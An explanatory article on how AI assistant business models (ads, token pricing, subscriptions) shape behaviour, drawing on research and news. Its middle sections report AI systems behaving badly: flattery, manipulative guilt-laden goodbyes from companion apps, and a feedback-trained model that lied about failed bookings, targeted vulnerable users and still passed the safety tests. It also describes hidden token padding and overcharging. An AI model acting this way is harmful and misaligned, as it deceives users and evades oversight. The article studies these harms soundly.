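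Zhang and colleagues find that competition shifts the balance further towards ad-free answers, since users can leave. In their simulations, companies that showed many ads earned more at first but ended up with fewer users and subscribers, and stopping the ads later didn't undo all the damage. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) gives some support to the assumption that ads drive people away, as it found that intrusive ads reduced engagement. But Zhang and colleagues also assume that seeing ads makes people more willing to pay for a plan without them, which gives a company some reason to make the free version annoying.

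*Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) adds to the simple formula the idea that a better answer can make the ad beside it worth more, perhaps because the model understands what the user wants to buy. In the paper's model, a company without competitors chooses the quality, number of ads and price of each plan. Ads can pay for a useful service for people who would otherwise get none. The company also makes its middle plans worse than it would without ads, to give people on the best plan less reason to switch down, and charges those people more for the same ad-free service.

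In this model, cheaper computing leads the company to offer better answers and show fewer ads to some users. If costs fall far enough, total ad revenue still rises, because the remaining ads are worth more. A moderate legal limit on ads can leave consumers better off than either no limit or a complete ban. Ji and colleagues base their assumed link between quality and ad value on what Google and Microsoft say about their ad systems. Nobody has yet measured the size of that link, so the direction of these results is more useful than any forecast based on them.

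### Paying by the token

Wren makes a profit of $3.15 per million tokens from a business that pays $5 per million. That is about 0.16 cents on a 500-token answer and about 1.7 cents on a 5,500-token answer. Wren therefore earns eleven times as much from the longer answer, even if both help the customer equally.

*Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows why competition may not remove this incentive. In one example, a user values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents, and two providers charge 25 per cent more than their costs. The first can answer with 70 per cent accuracy at a cost of 25 cents, or reason for longer and reach 90 per cent for $1.

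| First provider | Value of accuracy | Price | Left for the user | Provider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning | $1.40 | $0.31 | $1.09 | $0.06 |
| More reasoning | $1.80 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 |

The second provider is so much worse that the user chooses the first one whether or not it uses more reasoning. The first provider therefore uses more reasoning and quadruples its profit, although the extra accuracy costs 75 cents to produce and is worth 40 cents. Using real open models and tests of mathematics, science and general questions, the researchers found that such choices could make the market up to 19 per cent inefficient. They propose an auction in which providers offer a price and an expected quality, and the winner's payment depends on how much more value it provides than the runner-up. This would work best for tasks where someone can check the quality, which excludes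 much of what people ask an assistant.

Customers can often choose how much a model reasons, but many keep the default. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu, 2026) models a provider that sets both the price per token and the default amount of reasoning. At a given price, users accept any default within a certain range, if they accept any. A provider that makes a good profit on each token would then tend to set the default near the top of that range.

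Another contract weakens the incentive to lengthen answers. In *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin find that the seller in their model profits most when customers commit to a budget in advance and then spend it on tokens priced at production cost. A longer answer then adds nothing directly to profit. The seller earns its money from the commitment, and extra use matters mainly because it may persuade the customer to renew.

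### Overstated counts and padded answers

A dishonest seller can charge more by overstating the number of tokens. Customers usually can't check the count, especially for reasoning they never see. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation, which says that hidden reasoning tokens "are billed as output tokens". According to *CoIn* (2025), they often outnumber the tokens in the answer by more than ten to one, so most of a bill can be for text the customer can't count.

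Providers can overcharge even for visible text, as Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) show in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* A model can build the same word from different tokens. It might write "Damascus" as "Dam" and "ascus", while the provider reports "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus" and charges for four tokens instead of two, although the customer receives the same text. A provider that overstates its token count by 25 per cent can also advertise $4 per million tokens instead of $5 and collect the same amount, so customers who compare list prices will prefer it.

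One remedy is to make the provider publish the probability the model gave each token, which would expose implausible splits. The researchers proved that finding the longest plausible split is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it efficiently in every case. But a dishonest provider only needs a fairly good split. The researchers' simple procedure splits a few tokens, checks whether the result is plausible, and reports the true count if it isn't. With a small Llama model set to produce unusually varied text, the procedure overcharged by up to 11.2 per cent under the loosest of three plausibility rules and 0.28 per cent under the strictest.

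The researchers show that overcharging is possible but don't accuse any company of it. They propose charging by the character instead. At four characters to a token, $5 per million tokens becomes $1.25 per million characters, and splitting a word into more tokens would no longer change the bill. The provider's margin would then vary with the text, because some languages and subjects need more tokens for the same number of characters. Providers would also still have an incentive to make answers longer.

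*The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied that second kind of overcharging, in which the provider counts honestly but secretly makes the model write more. It tested five methods, from a hidden instruction to retraining, on four open models. Each method made answers more than ten times as long on average, while accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. An AI judge rated 97 per cent of the answers produced with the hidden instruction as natural.

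One way to detect padding from outside is to send a service each question twice, once unchanged and once with a request that lengthens the answer. A normal service writes much more the second time, but the increase is smaller if the service already pads its answers. A test of 15 third-party services that resell access to OpenAI's models, using 20 questions for each, found signs of padding in 7.

Chen and colleagues say that this doesn't prove intent, and their results give another reason for caution. The test flagged 7 of the 11 services selling newer models, while all four selling the old GPT-4o mini scored zero. The newer models may just respond less to a request for length, and the researchers had measured the test's false alarms only on other companies' open models. But two services selling the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, got quite different scores, which a difference between models can't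 explain, though chance might. The result is a good reason to audit resellers, but it is weak evidence that half of them cheat, and we can learn very little from it about OpenAI itself.

### What the formula leaves out

Companies may accept a loss today in order to grow. A free user who costs Wren $1.70 a year is worth keeping if the chance that they buy a $400 subscription is more than about 0.4 per cent each year. If Wren gave that user ten reasoning answers a day, the chance would have to be about 9 per cent. Axios compares AI companies to Uber and Amazon, which attracted customers with low prices and raised them later. A company with that plan may encourage use that loses money now because it hopes for later revenue, which the one-month formula leaves out.

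Conversations can also help a company train better models. If *d* is the value of a message as training data, extra use is profitable when F × s′(q) + a + p + d exceeds *c*. If a conversation were worth a tenth of a cent, that alone would cover the cost of a short answer. The value is hard to estimate and surely varies, since a company learns very little from the millionth request for a birthday poem but may learn something from a difficult programming session with a clear result.

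Overcharging is risky for a company that depends on its reputation. The business in the first table pays about $840 a month and gives Wren a margin of about $530. Overstating its tokens by 10 per cent would bring in another $84 a month. But if the customer would otherwise stay for 20 months, losing it would cost Wren about $10,500, so the fraud pays only if the chance of losing the account because of it is below 0.8 per cent a month. A famous company would risk many accounts at once, while a little-known reseller that can close and reopen under another name has much less to lose. Chen and colleagues found their suspicious results among resellers.

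Business buyers also care about more than the token bill. Rolfes assumes that each failed attempt at an office task costs the customer $17 in staff time. Including that cost, a completed task costs $2.56 with Claude Opus 4.8 at a 90 per cent success rate, and $5.83 with Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, which has a much lower token bill but a 75 per cent success rate. Both success rates are assumed rather than measured, but this calculation explains why many businesses pay for the more reliable model.

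It is less clear whether this protects them from padding. The seller will lose customers if extra text delays the work or causes mistakes. But tokens account for only about 67 cents of the $2.56. If Opus used twice as many without becoming slower or less reliable, a completed task would cost $3.22, still well below Muse Spark's cost. A buyer who cares mainly about finishing the work may therefore overlook a lot of waste.

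The formula also treats the assistant's quality and safety as fixed. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells to competing firms. In the model, the provider invests more in safety and earns a larger profit when it charges subscription fees. This is a reason to consider how companies charge when comparing their safety spending, though a theoretical model can't show that the form of payment has affected any real budget.

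### Who can pay for whom

With 5.6 per cent of users paying, each subscriber has to support about 17 free users. In the first table, those 17 together lose the company about $28 a year, which a light subscriber's $237 margin easily covers. If each of them got ten reasoning answers a day, together they would lose it about $600, and even a light subscriber would cover less than half of that. The real loss falls somewhere in between, and companies can control it by limiting the expensive answers.

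OpenAI's accounts suggest that revenue from its paying customers could cover the cost of its free users in 2025. After OpenAI paid for paying users' computing and Microsoft's share, about $6 billion of revenue remained. Free users cost $4 billion, which used up most of the money that might otherwise have gone to research.

Google and Meta can draw on much larger businesses. Rolfes argues that Meta can sell Muse Spark near or below cost because it earns its money from ads elsewhere, although his estimate of that cost may be too high for a cheap model. Google also has ad revenue, and it makes its own chips. xAI, the maker of Grok, relies on its owner, SpaceX. Rolfes estimates that SpaceX's AI business lost more than $6 billion in 2025, against annualised revenue of about $3.2 billion.

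Anthropic has no advertising business, but it has business customers and a lot of cash. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. It could subsidise heavy subscribers for a long time, though much of that money is committed to computing contracts.

The subsidy from light subscribers is easier to lose. Axios cites figures from the expense-tracking company Ramp showing that 28 per cent of companies' spending on OpenAI's chat products went through personal plans in February 2026. People who use an assistant for work are more likely to be heavy users, so they make personal plans more expensive to serve. Light users, meanwhile, have the most to gain from a cheaper plan. If they move from $20 a month to $8, each still earns the company about $93 a year, but that covers the loss on only 0.7 heavy subscribers instead of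 1.8. The company then has to raise prices for heavy users, tighten their limits or find the money elsewhere.

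## Testing whether an assistant is built to keep people using it

A company gains from extra use only when that use brings in more from advertising, usage charges and renewals than the answers cost. It then has a motive to make its assistant hard to stop using, but that motive and heavy use are both weak evidence that it has done so. An outsider can learn more from what the company rewards in training, the numbers its managers use to choose between versions, the features that prompt people to return, and what the assistant writes when someone tries to leave.

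### Signs of engagement optimisation

An honest attempt to please users can look a lot like engagement optimisation. Both can make answers friendlier or more sycophantic, because people tend to rate agreement highly. They differ when people like something in the moment but regret it later. A company that wants to please its users will try to find out about the regret and accept less use to reduce it, while one that mainly wants use will keep whichever version people use more.

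| Where to look | Fits an honest attempt to please | Points to a commercial motive |
|---|---|---|
| Training signals | Ratings of whether an answer helped, some collected days later | Rewards for longer chats, return visits or purchases |
| Product metrics | Managers drop a popular version after staff warn that it flatters people | Managers release it because people come back more often |
| Features | Reminders the user asked for | Streaks, teasers and unrequested messages |
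| Goodbyes | A short farewell | Guilt or cliffhangers, especially on accounts where extra use earns money |

Anyone can test the last of these. Suppose a tester says goodbye to Wren's assistant 200 times on free accounts with ads and 200 times on paid accounts, and gets a guilt-laden or teasing reply 30 per cent of the time on the free accounts and 10 per cent on the paid ones. The 20-point gap has a margin of error of about 8 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If Wren trained one model on everyone's ratings, there would be no obvious reason for the two groups to get different replies. The tester would still have to check that both groups get the same model.

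The tester also needs a definition of a hook, and *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) offers a usable one in its instructions for an AI judge. The judge looks for cliffhangers, loose ends that give the user a reason to return, guilt about the user's absence, excitement at the user's presence, and invitations to return that aren't tied to a concrete task. It ignores all of these if the user asked for a chatty companion. The instructions also count suggestions to try something and report back, which seems too strict, since a physiotherapist might say the same thing. A count of hooks is therefore more informative when compared with a count from human advisers.

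None of this reveals a motive directly. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collected users' own explanations for sycophancy. Some blamed training in which human raters reward validation, while many others thought it was a deliberate business decision. These explanations are guesses, although users are well placed to notice the flattery itself.

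### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI released over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A week later, OpenAI published its own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to write responses that score well on several reward signals. These signals measure things like whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main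 reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented scores shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If the ratings count for a fifth of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. If they count for two-fifths, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8. The flattering answer takes the lead once the ratings count for more than a third. This can happen without anyone wanting a flattering assistant, and a developer who increases the weight of the ratings gradually may see no warning before that point.

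None of the tests OpenAI required for release measured sycophancy, although the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. The new version did well on automated tests of mathematics, coding and chat, and the safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the good results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

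Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day. It promised to test for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B results look good, and to give more weight to its testers' impressions. In its first statement, quoted in a post on its forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

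*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a later New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that in the A/B test, people who tried the new version, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH sounded too eager to keep the conversation going, but was overruled. OpenAI's account lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure, but it doesn't mention return visits as a reason for the release.

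The version that OpenAI restored, called GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described it as more balanced, but Sam Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. So a model that was still sycophantic, though less so than the one it replaced, remained the default until August.

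This is good evidence that return visits influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update over staff objections. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI set out to build a habit-forming assistant. The training signal was users' approval, which a company honestly trying to please people might also have chosen. OpenAI also withdrew the update within days, but users were already mocking ChatGPT in public by then, so the withdrawal doesn't settle what OpenAI intended.

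### Time spent and return visits

OpenAI said in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and cares more about whether people leave having done what they came to do. It also said that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. It added that people ChatGPT helps will "decide to subscribe for the long haul".

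People often quote the part of OpenAI's statement about time spent without the part about return visits. Someone who asks ChatGPT one question every morning counts as a daily user, while someone who chats with it for five hours every Sunday does not, despite spending far more time on it. A company that charges a flat fee would much rather have the first user, who costs little to serve and has a habit worth paying for. OpenAI's statement can therefore be true even of a company that works hard to create habits.

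The same statement announced reminders to take a break during long sessions. These may help people, but they are weak evidence of self-restraint, because a long session on a flat-fee or free account mostly adds to the provider's costs.

OpenAI's next decision is stronger evidence that it cares about more than how much people use its assistant. Three days later it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated people less and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the advocacy group Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems. Some users complained that it was cold.

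In October, however, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. He wrote that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Customers could soon choose a friendlier personality. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute their account of the message to four employees who could see it.

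This message is the strongest evidence that commercial pressure affected ChatGPT's personality, since it connects a complaint about the model's manner with a usage target. It doesn't show that OpenAI trained a model to hit the target, since faster answers or better search could also have helped reach it. And the pressure Turley named was competition, which a company can face at any profit margin.

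### Training a model on approval

Experiments can show what happens when developers train a model for users' approval. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on a small Llama model that Meta had already trained to be safe. The researchers let the model talk to simulated users, collected the equivalent of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, trained it on those ratings, and repeated the process.

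Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When simulated users wanted to take drugs and rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them. It also learned to tell users that a flight booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, because they couldn't see the error and gave good ratings.

The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the users in the therapy conversations vulnerable in this way. The model learned to recognise them from clues in their background and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. An A/B test that averages over all users could easily miss this behaviour too. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15 per cent of its users, about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That share is far too small to noticeably change an average.

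Adding safety examples, even until they made up three-quarters of the training data, barely changed the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Filtering out bad conversations stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it then learned to talk users out of booking at all.

Williams and colleagues used models instead of people to supply the ratings. The vulnerable users' profiles often described them as gullible, though the results didn't depend on that description. The study is also two years old and used small models. It shows that training for approval can produce manipulation even with no commercial motive in the training signal, but it doesn't establish how often this happens in real products.

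El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, added competition by training two small open models to win over simulated audiences with sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. On social media, a 7.5 per cent gain in engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation, and in sales, a 6.3 per cent gain came with 14 per cent more deceptive marketing. The models wrote for audiences rather than chatting with users, so the percentages don't transfer to assistants. The experiment fits Turley's account better than an explanation based on thin margins, because it involved competition but no costs to cover.

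At least one company has openly trained for engagement, so its training signal doesn't have to be inferred from how its product behaves. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine et al., 2023) describes how the companion app Chai selected responses that were likely to keep users talking. Conversations became up to 70 per cent longer, and retention rose by more than 30 per cent.

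### Whether agreement brings people back

The commercial argument also requires that sycophancy makes people return. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common sycophancy is in 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others. The models sided with the writer, on average, in 51 per cent of 2,000 Reddit posts in which the forum's community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed people's actions much more often than human advisers, who did so 39 per cent of the time.

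The figures for general advice count only the answers that took a clear side, about 885 of 3,027 for a typical model. Most answers were neutral or only implied agreement. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

Cheng and colleagues (2025, preprint) then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had told to treat the person's behaviour either as reasonable or as unreasonable. People who got the agreeable version became 25 per cent more convinced that they were right and 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They were also 13 per cent more likely to say they would use the model again.

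That 13 per cent figure has two weaknesses. People only said they intended to come back, and nobody checked whether they did. The comparison model was also instructed to find fault with them, so part of the gap may come from dislike of criticism. A neutral assistant would be a fairer comparison. OpenAI's test of HH is better evidence on whether people come back, since it recorded what they did.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) used the fairer design. It compared an agreeable AI with a neutral one that presented several points of view, and in two of its studies also with one that challenged people. All versions had the same instructions on tone and format and differed only in how they treated the user's opinions. Over time, the agreeable AI made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding. If that holds outside the laboratory,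 sycophancy could increase use by making other people less appealing to talk to, and a company that looked only at retention would see the increase but not the harm behind it.

Knowing about flattery may not protect people from it. In the interviews and focus groups of *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), people who used assistants for emotional support called it "glazing", and those who recognised it still felt drawn in by it. One focus-group participant spoke of "hacks that they're using to drive engagement". However, the interviews are evidence of how flattery affects users, and provide little evidence of the companies' reasons for it.

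### Replies to a goodbye

The evidence that a product is built to keep people using it is much stronger for companion apps, which offer artificial friends or partners. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six of these apps responded to a total of 1,200 goodbyes. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, and then said it was leaving. In 37 per cent of cases the companion answered with one of six manipulative tactics, such as guilt ("You're leaving already?") or offering a selfie.

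Users said goodbye in about 12 per cent of conversations in two of the datasets the researchers examined and 23 per cent in a third, and did so more often after longer chats. If users say goodbye in 12 per cent of conversations, a companion that uses a hook after 37 per cent of goodbyes would use one in about 4 per cent of all conversations, and those would tend to be with its most engaged users.

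The researchers also tested the tactics on 3,300 American adults. The most effective one produced up to 14 times as much activity after the goodbye as a plain farewell. The multiple is so large partly because most people stop typing once they have said goodbye. Curiosity and anger explained the extra activity, not enjoyment, so the replies don't seem to have worked by pleasing people.

The tactics also made people more likely to say they would quit, complain to others and see grounds for legal action. For an ordinary assistant with a flat fee, using them makes no financial sense, because five extra short answers cost about half a cent and bring in nothing, while the company risks losing a subscriber worth perhaps $400. Companion apps risk less, because each user is worth less to them. De Freitas and colleagues note that these apps lose many of their users in the long run anyway. Several of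 the apps can also earn money from a longer chat, because they show ads or sell extras during it.

One of the six apps, Flourish, is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, and at the time it had neither ads nor paid extras. The researchers predicted that it would not manipulate people, and they found no case where it did. This fits a commercial explanation for manipulation, but one app isn't enough to separate the effect of revenue from that of purpose, because people who build a mental health product have other reasons to let users leave.

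### Heavy users

Researchers from OpenAI and MIT ran a randomised trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes, and that using voice made no difference.

The trial can't show that heavy use harms people, though many accounts treat its findings as proof. The researchers assigned people at random to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but people chose for themselves how long to chat. Lonely people may simply have chatted more. A trial that limited some people's use at random would answer the question.

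If heavy use does cause harm, the way a company charges affects whether it gains from that use. Under a flat fee, the company loses money on its heaviest users, so their cutting back would help both them and its finances. Where ads bring in more than each answer costs, the heaviest users earn the company the most.

### Revenue before users

On 3 December 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff in a memo that the company's most important metric would be "time-discounted revenue", meaning expected future revenue converted to its value today. He called weekly users a proxy that requires "a second step to turn into revenue", and told staff to plan six months ahead because two years is too long in AI. *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the memo from Bloomberg's report.

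At first sight, this should reduce the pressure to make ChatGPT habit-forming. The metric that Brockman demoted is close to the one that favoured HH. A free user who chats every day but never pays brings in no revenue and uses chips that could serve a paying customer. Brockman made a similar point when he wrote that computing power saved through efficiency can go to work that earns money. OpenAI also seems to have got better at turning users into paying customers. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026) gives OpenAI's December figures as 1.2 billion weekly users and 100 million paying subscribers, or 8.3 per cent. In February the share was 5.6 per cent, though the two counts may not cover the same plans.

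But revenue includes advertising, which grows with the number of messages. The short horizon could do more damage than the choice of metric. If 5 per cent of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber paying $20 a month pays $400 in total, but only about $106 of that in the first six months. Staff who count only those six months will underestimate the cost of a trick that raises sales now and drives subscribers away later by almost a factor of four. The harms of sycophancy also tend to appear slowly. Discounted revenue would still include the later losses if staff estimated them honestly, but they are much harder to estimate than next month's sales.

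The memo probably reduces the reward for prolonging free, ad-free chats and increases it for anything that sells subscriptions or ads quickly. *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears* (Faisal, 2026) also quotes Brockman telling staff to resist pressures that "get in the way of the mission", and a person familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that OpenAI still intends to increase its weekly users. The memo is only days old, so it can't yet have changed the product. The first useful sign of its effect would be which metric OpenAI uses to decide its next close call between two versions of ChatGPT.

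### Companion-chatbot law

Legislators have started to limit how companies can act on this motive. California's SB 243, in effect since 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but not bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is an AI wherever a reasonable person might be misled, and must have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours to take a break. New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to remind all users every three hours that the companion isn't human.

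SB 243 lets people harmed by a violation sue for the greater of their losses or $1,000 per violation. A single successful $1,000 claim equals a year's advertising revenue from nearly 600 free users at $1.70 each, so companies have good reason to comply.

The requirements, however, do little about engagement. A reminder every three hours never reaches someone who visits for ten minutes, six times a day. An early version of the bill would have required operators to prevent unpredictable rewards and other encouragement to use a chatbot more, but legislators removed that part. Disclosure may not help much either. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some people that a sycophantic reply came from a human and others that it came from an AI, and found no significant difference in its effect on their judgement. The lawsuits may be a stronger restraint. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five for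 wrongful death, and a company that loses such a case has to pay for a manipulative design whatever the statute requires.

### How far margins explain it

Sycophancy alone is poor evidence of a commercial motive. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, and the seven open-weight ones flattered people too. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer often earns nothing from a longer conversation. Training on human preferences explains the flattery more simply than a revenue motive does.

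The GPT-4o episode involved a commercial metric, but thin margins don't explain it well. ChatGPT had no ads in April 2025, so each extra answer to a free user cost OpenAI money. If that cost had driven the decision, a version that brought people back more often would have looked worse. But return visits could also lead to subscriptions, keep people away from Google and impress investors. Growth and competition explain the episode better, and Turley explicitly cited competition in the October message.

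Revenue and design are most closely connected in companion apps. Chai trained its models for engagement, and apps that earn money during the chat used tactics that users disliked. An app with a high margin would have more reason to prolong a chat than one that was barely breaking even, but even for companion apps, nobody outside the companies knows what each answer earns or costs.

ChatGPT's advertising allows a better test. OpenAI introduced ads in the United States in February 2026 and in other countries at different times after that. A researcher with saved conversations could count hooks before and after ads arrived in each country, both on accounts that got ads and on paid plans that didn't. If hooks increased only where ads appeared, revenue per answer would be the likely cause. If they increased everywhere at once, a change in training would be more likely, since OpenAI usually updates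 its models for all countries together.

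## Testing whether advertising changes the answers

Advertising could change what an assistant recommends even if it doesn't make the assistant harder to stop using. Someone who asks which mattress to buy can't tell whether payments from mattress companies changed the answer. An outsider can compare answers given with and without ads, but the differences to look for depend on what the advertisers pay for.

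### How ChatGPT's ads work

ChatGPT shows ads to adults on the free plan and the cheaper Go plan. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and how the user has responded to earlier ads. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. Users can turn off personalisation, and free users can turn off ads if they accept fewer messages a day.

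OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* shows that ChatGPT ads reached 89 countries on 21 October, not in August as EconoTimes seemed to suggest. Most ads appear in a labelled box below the answer. In October, OpenAI also added picture ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image (OpenAI, *Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026).

Advertisers pay per thousand views or per click, at prices set by what *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) calls a relevance-weighted second-price auction. In the usual version, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to keep its result above the runner-up's. Suppose a gym bids $3 a click with a relevance of 0.5, and a meal-kit company bids $2 with a relevance of 0.9. The meal-kit company wins with 1.8 against the gym's 1.5, and pays about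 $1.67 a click (1.5 ÷ 0.9).

Advertisers can also write "context hints", which describe in ordinary language what they sell, who might want it and when. *CHO-Bench* (Zhang, Fei and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked ChatGPT how to build muscle and saw an ad for high-protein meals. The user hadn't mentioned food, but ChatGPT's answer had discussed protein.

OpenAI selects ads separately from writing the answer, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). A language model reads the chat and picks candidate ads, and if the ad service fails, the answer still arrives on time. This separation makes it hard for a particular ad to influence a particular answer. But a company could still train the answering model to bring up subjects that attract expensive ads. The muscle example shows how a mention of protein that isn't meant to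 sell anything can create a place for an ad.

### What each kind of payment rewards

Suppose a user asks Wren's assistant for headphones. A $100 pair would suit the user best, but a $180 pair would earn Wren more. The table uses invented rates to show what Wren would earn from each answer.

| How Wren earns money | Honest answer | Bent answer | What the bent answer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad beside the answer, $2 a click | 2 cents | 4 cents | Praises the advertised pair, which raises clicks from 1 to 2 per cent |
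| Sponsored item in the answer, 5 cents a mention | nothing | 5 cents | Mentions the sponsor's pair |
| Commission of 2 per cent, if 5 per cent of users buy | 10 cents | 18 cents | Recommends the dearer pair |

With an ad beside the answer, Wren gains only indirectly from biasing the answer, for example by leaving it slightly incomplete so that the ad looks more useful. With a sponsored item, the advertiser pays for the mention itself, whether or not it helps anyone. A commission gives Wren some reason to recommend things people will be happy with, since they might return a bad purchase, but it also gives Wren a reason to favour expensive products and shops that pay commission.

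In an interview quoted by DesignRush, Sam Altman once suggested a 2 per cent fee on things people buy through Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for longer investigations. He added that OpenAI would never take money to change placement. If every seller paid the same percentage, OpenAI would have no reason to favour one of two equally priced brands, but it would still have a reason to favour more expensive products, because its fee would be larger.

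### What the companies have promised

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out five principles in January, before any ads ran:

- Advertising supports the company's mission by making AI more accessible.
- Ads don't influence answers, and they stay separate and clearly labelled.
- Advertisers can't see conversations, and OpenAI never sells them users' data.
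- Users control how OpenAI uses their data and can always pay for a version without ads.
- OpenAI doesn't optimise for time spent, and it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

OpenAI used the same five headings when it launched the ads in February. But under the last one, it wrote about helping people discover products and left out the sentences on time spent and revenue, though it didn't withdraw them. It described the ban on ads near health, mental health and politics as a rule for the test, but said answers would always remain independent.

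OpenAI could keep ads from influencing any answer and still choose between two versions of ChatGPT by how much money each brings in. Its promise to optimise answers for helpfulness would rule that out, but outsiders have no direct way to check. Such a check matters more because the December memo made revenue the company's main metric.

In February Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads. Its *Claude is a space to think* accepts that advertising does good elsewhere, but argues that it is incompatible with an assistant that acts "unambiguously in our users' interests". The company ruled out even sponsored links beside the conversation, so users don't have to trust that ads are kept separate from answers, which they couldn't check. The promise costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. Anthropic also hasn't made the promise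 permanent. A reader's comment under MacRumors' *Anthropic Promises Claude Will Remain Ad-Free* (2026) quotes the company as saying that if it needs to revisit the choice, "we'll be transparent about our reasons".

Google puts ads above and below AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, and in some countries inside them. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Google had no current plans for ads in the Gemini app. Microsoft's Copilot had ads before ChatGPT did (Forrester, *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, 2026), and Microsoft keeps them separate from the answer. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in Grok's suggestions. This was a plan, not a published policy, but it would put paid placements inside the answer.

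Meta uses people's text and voice chats with Meta AI to target ads on its social networks, except in the UK, the EU and South Korea, according to *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026). Meta says it won't use conversations about subjects such as health, political views and sexual orientation. Because the ads appear outside the chat, the company has little reason to recommend a particular product there, but some reason to get people talking about what they might buy.

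### Hitzig's resignation and the argument from access

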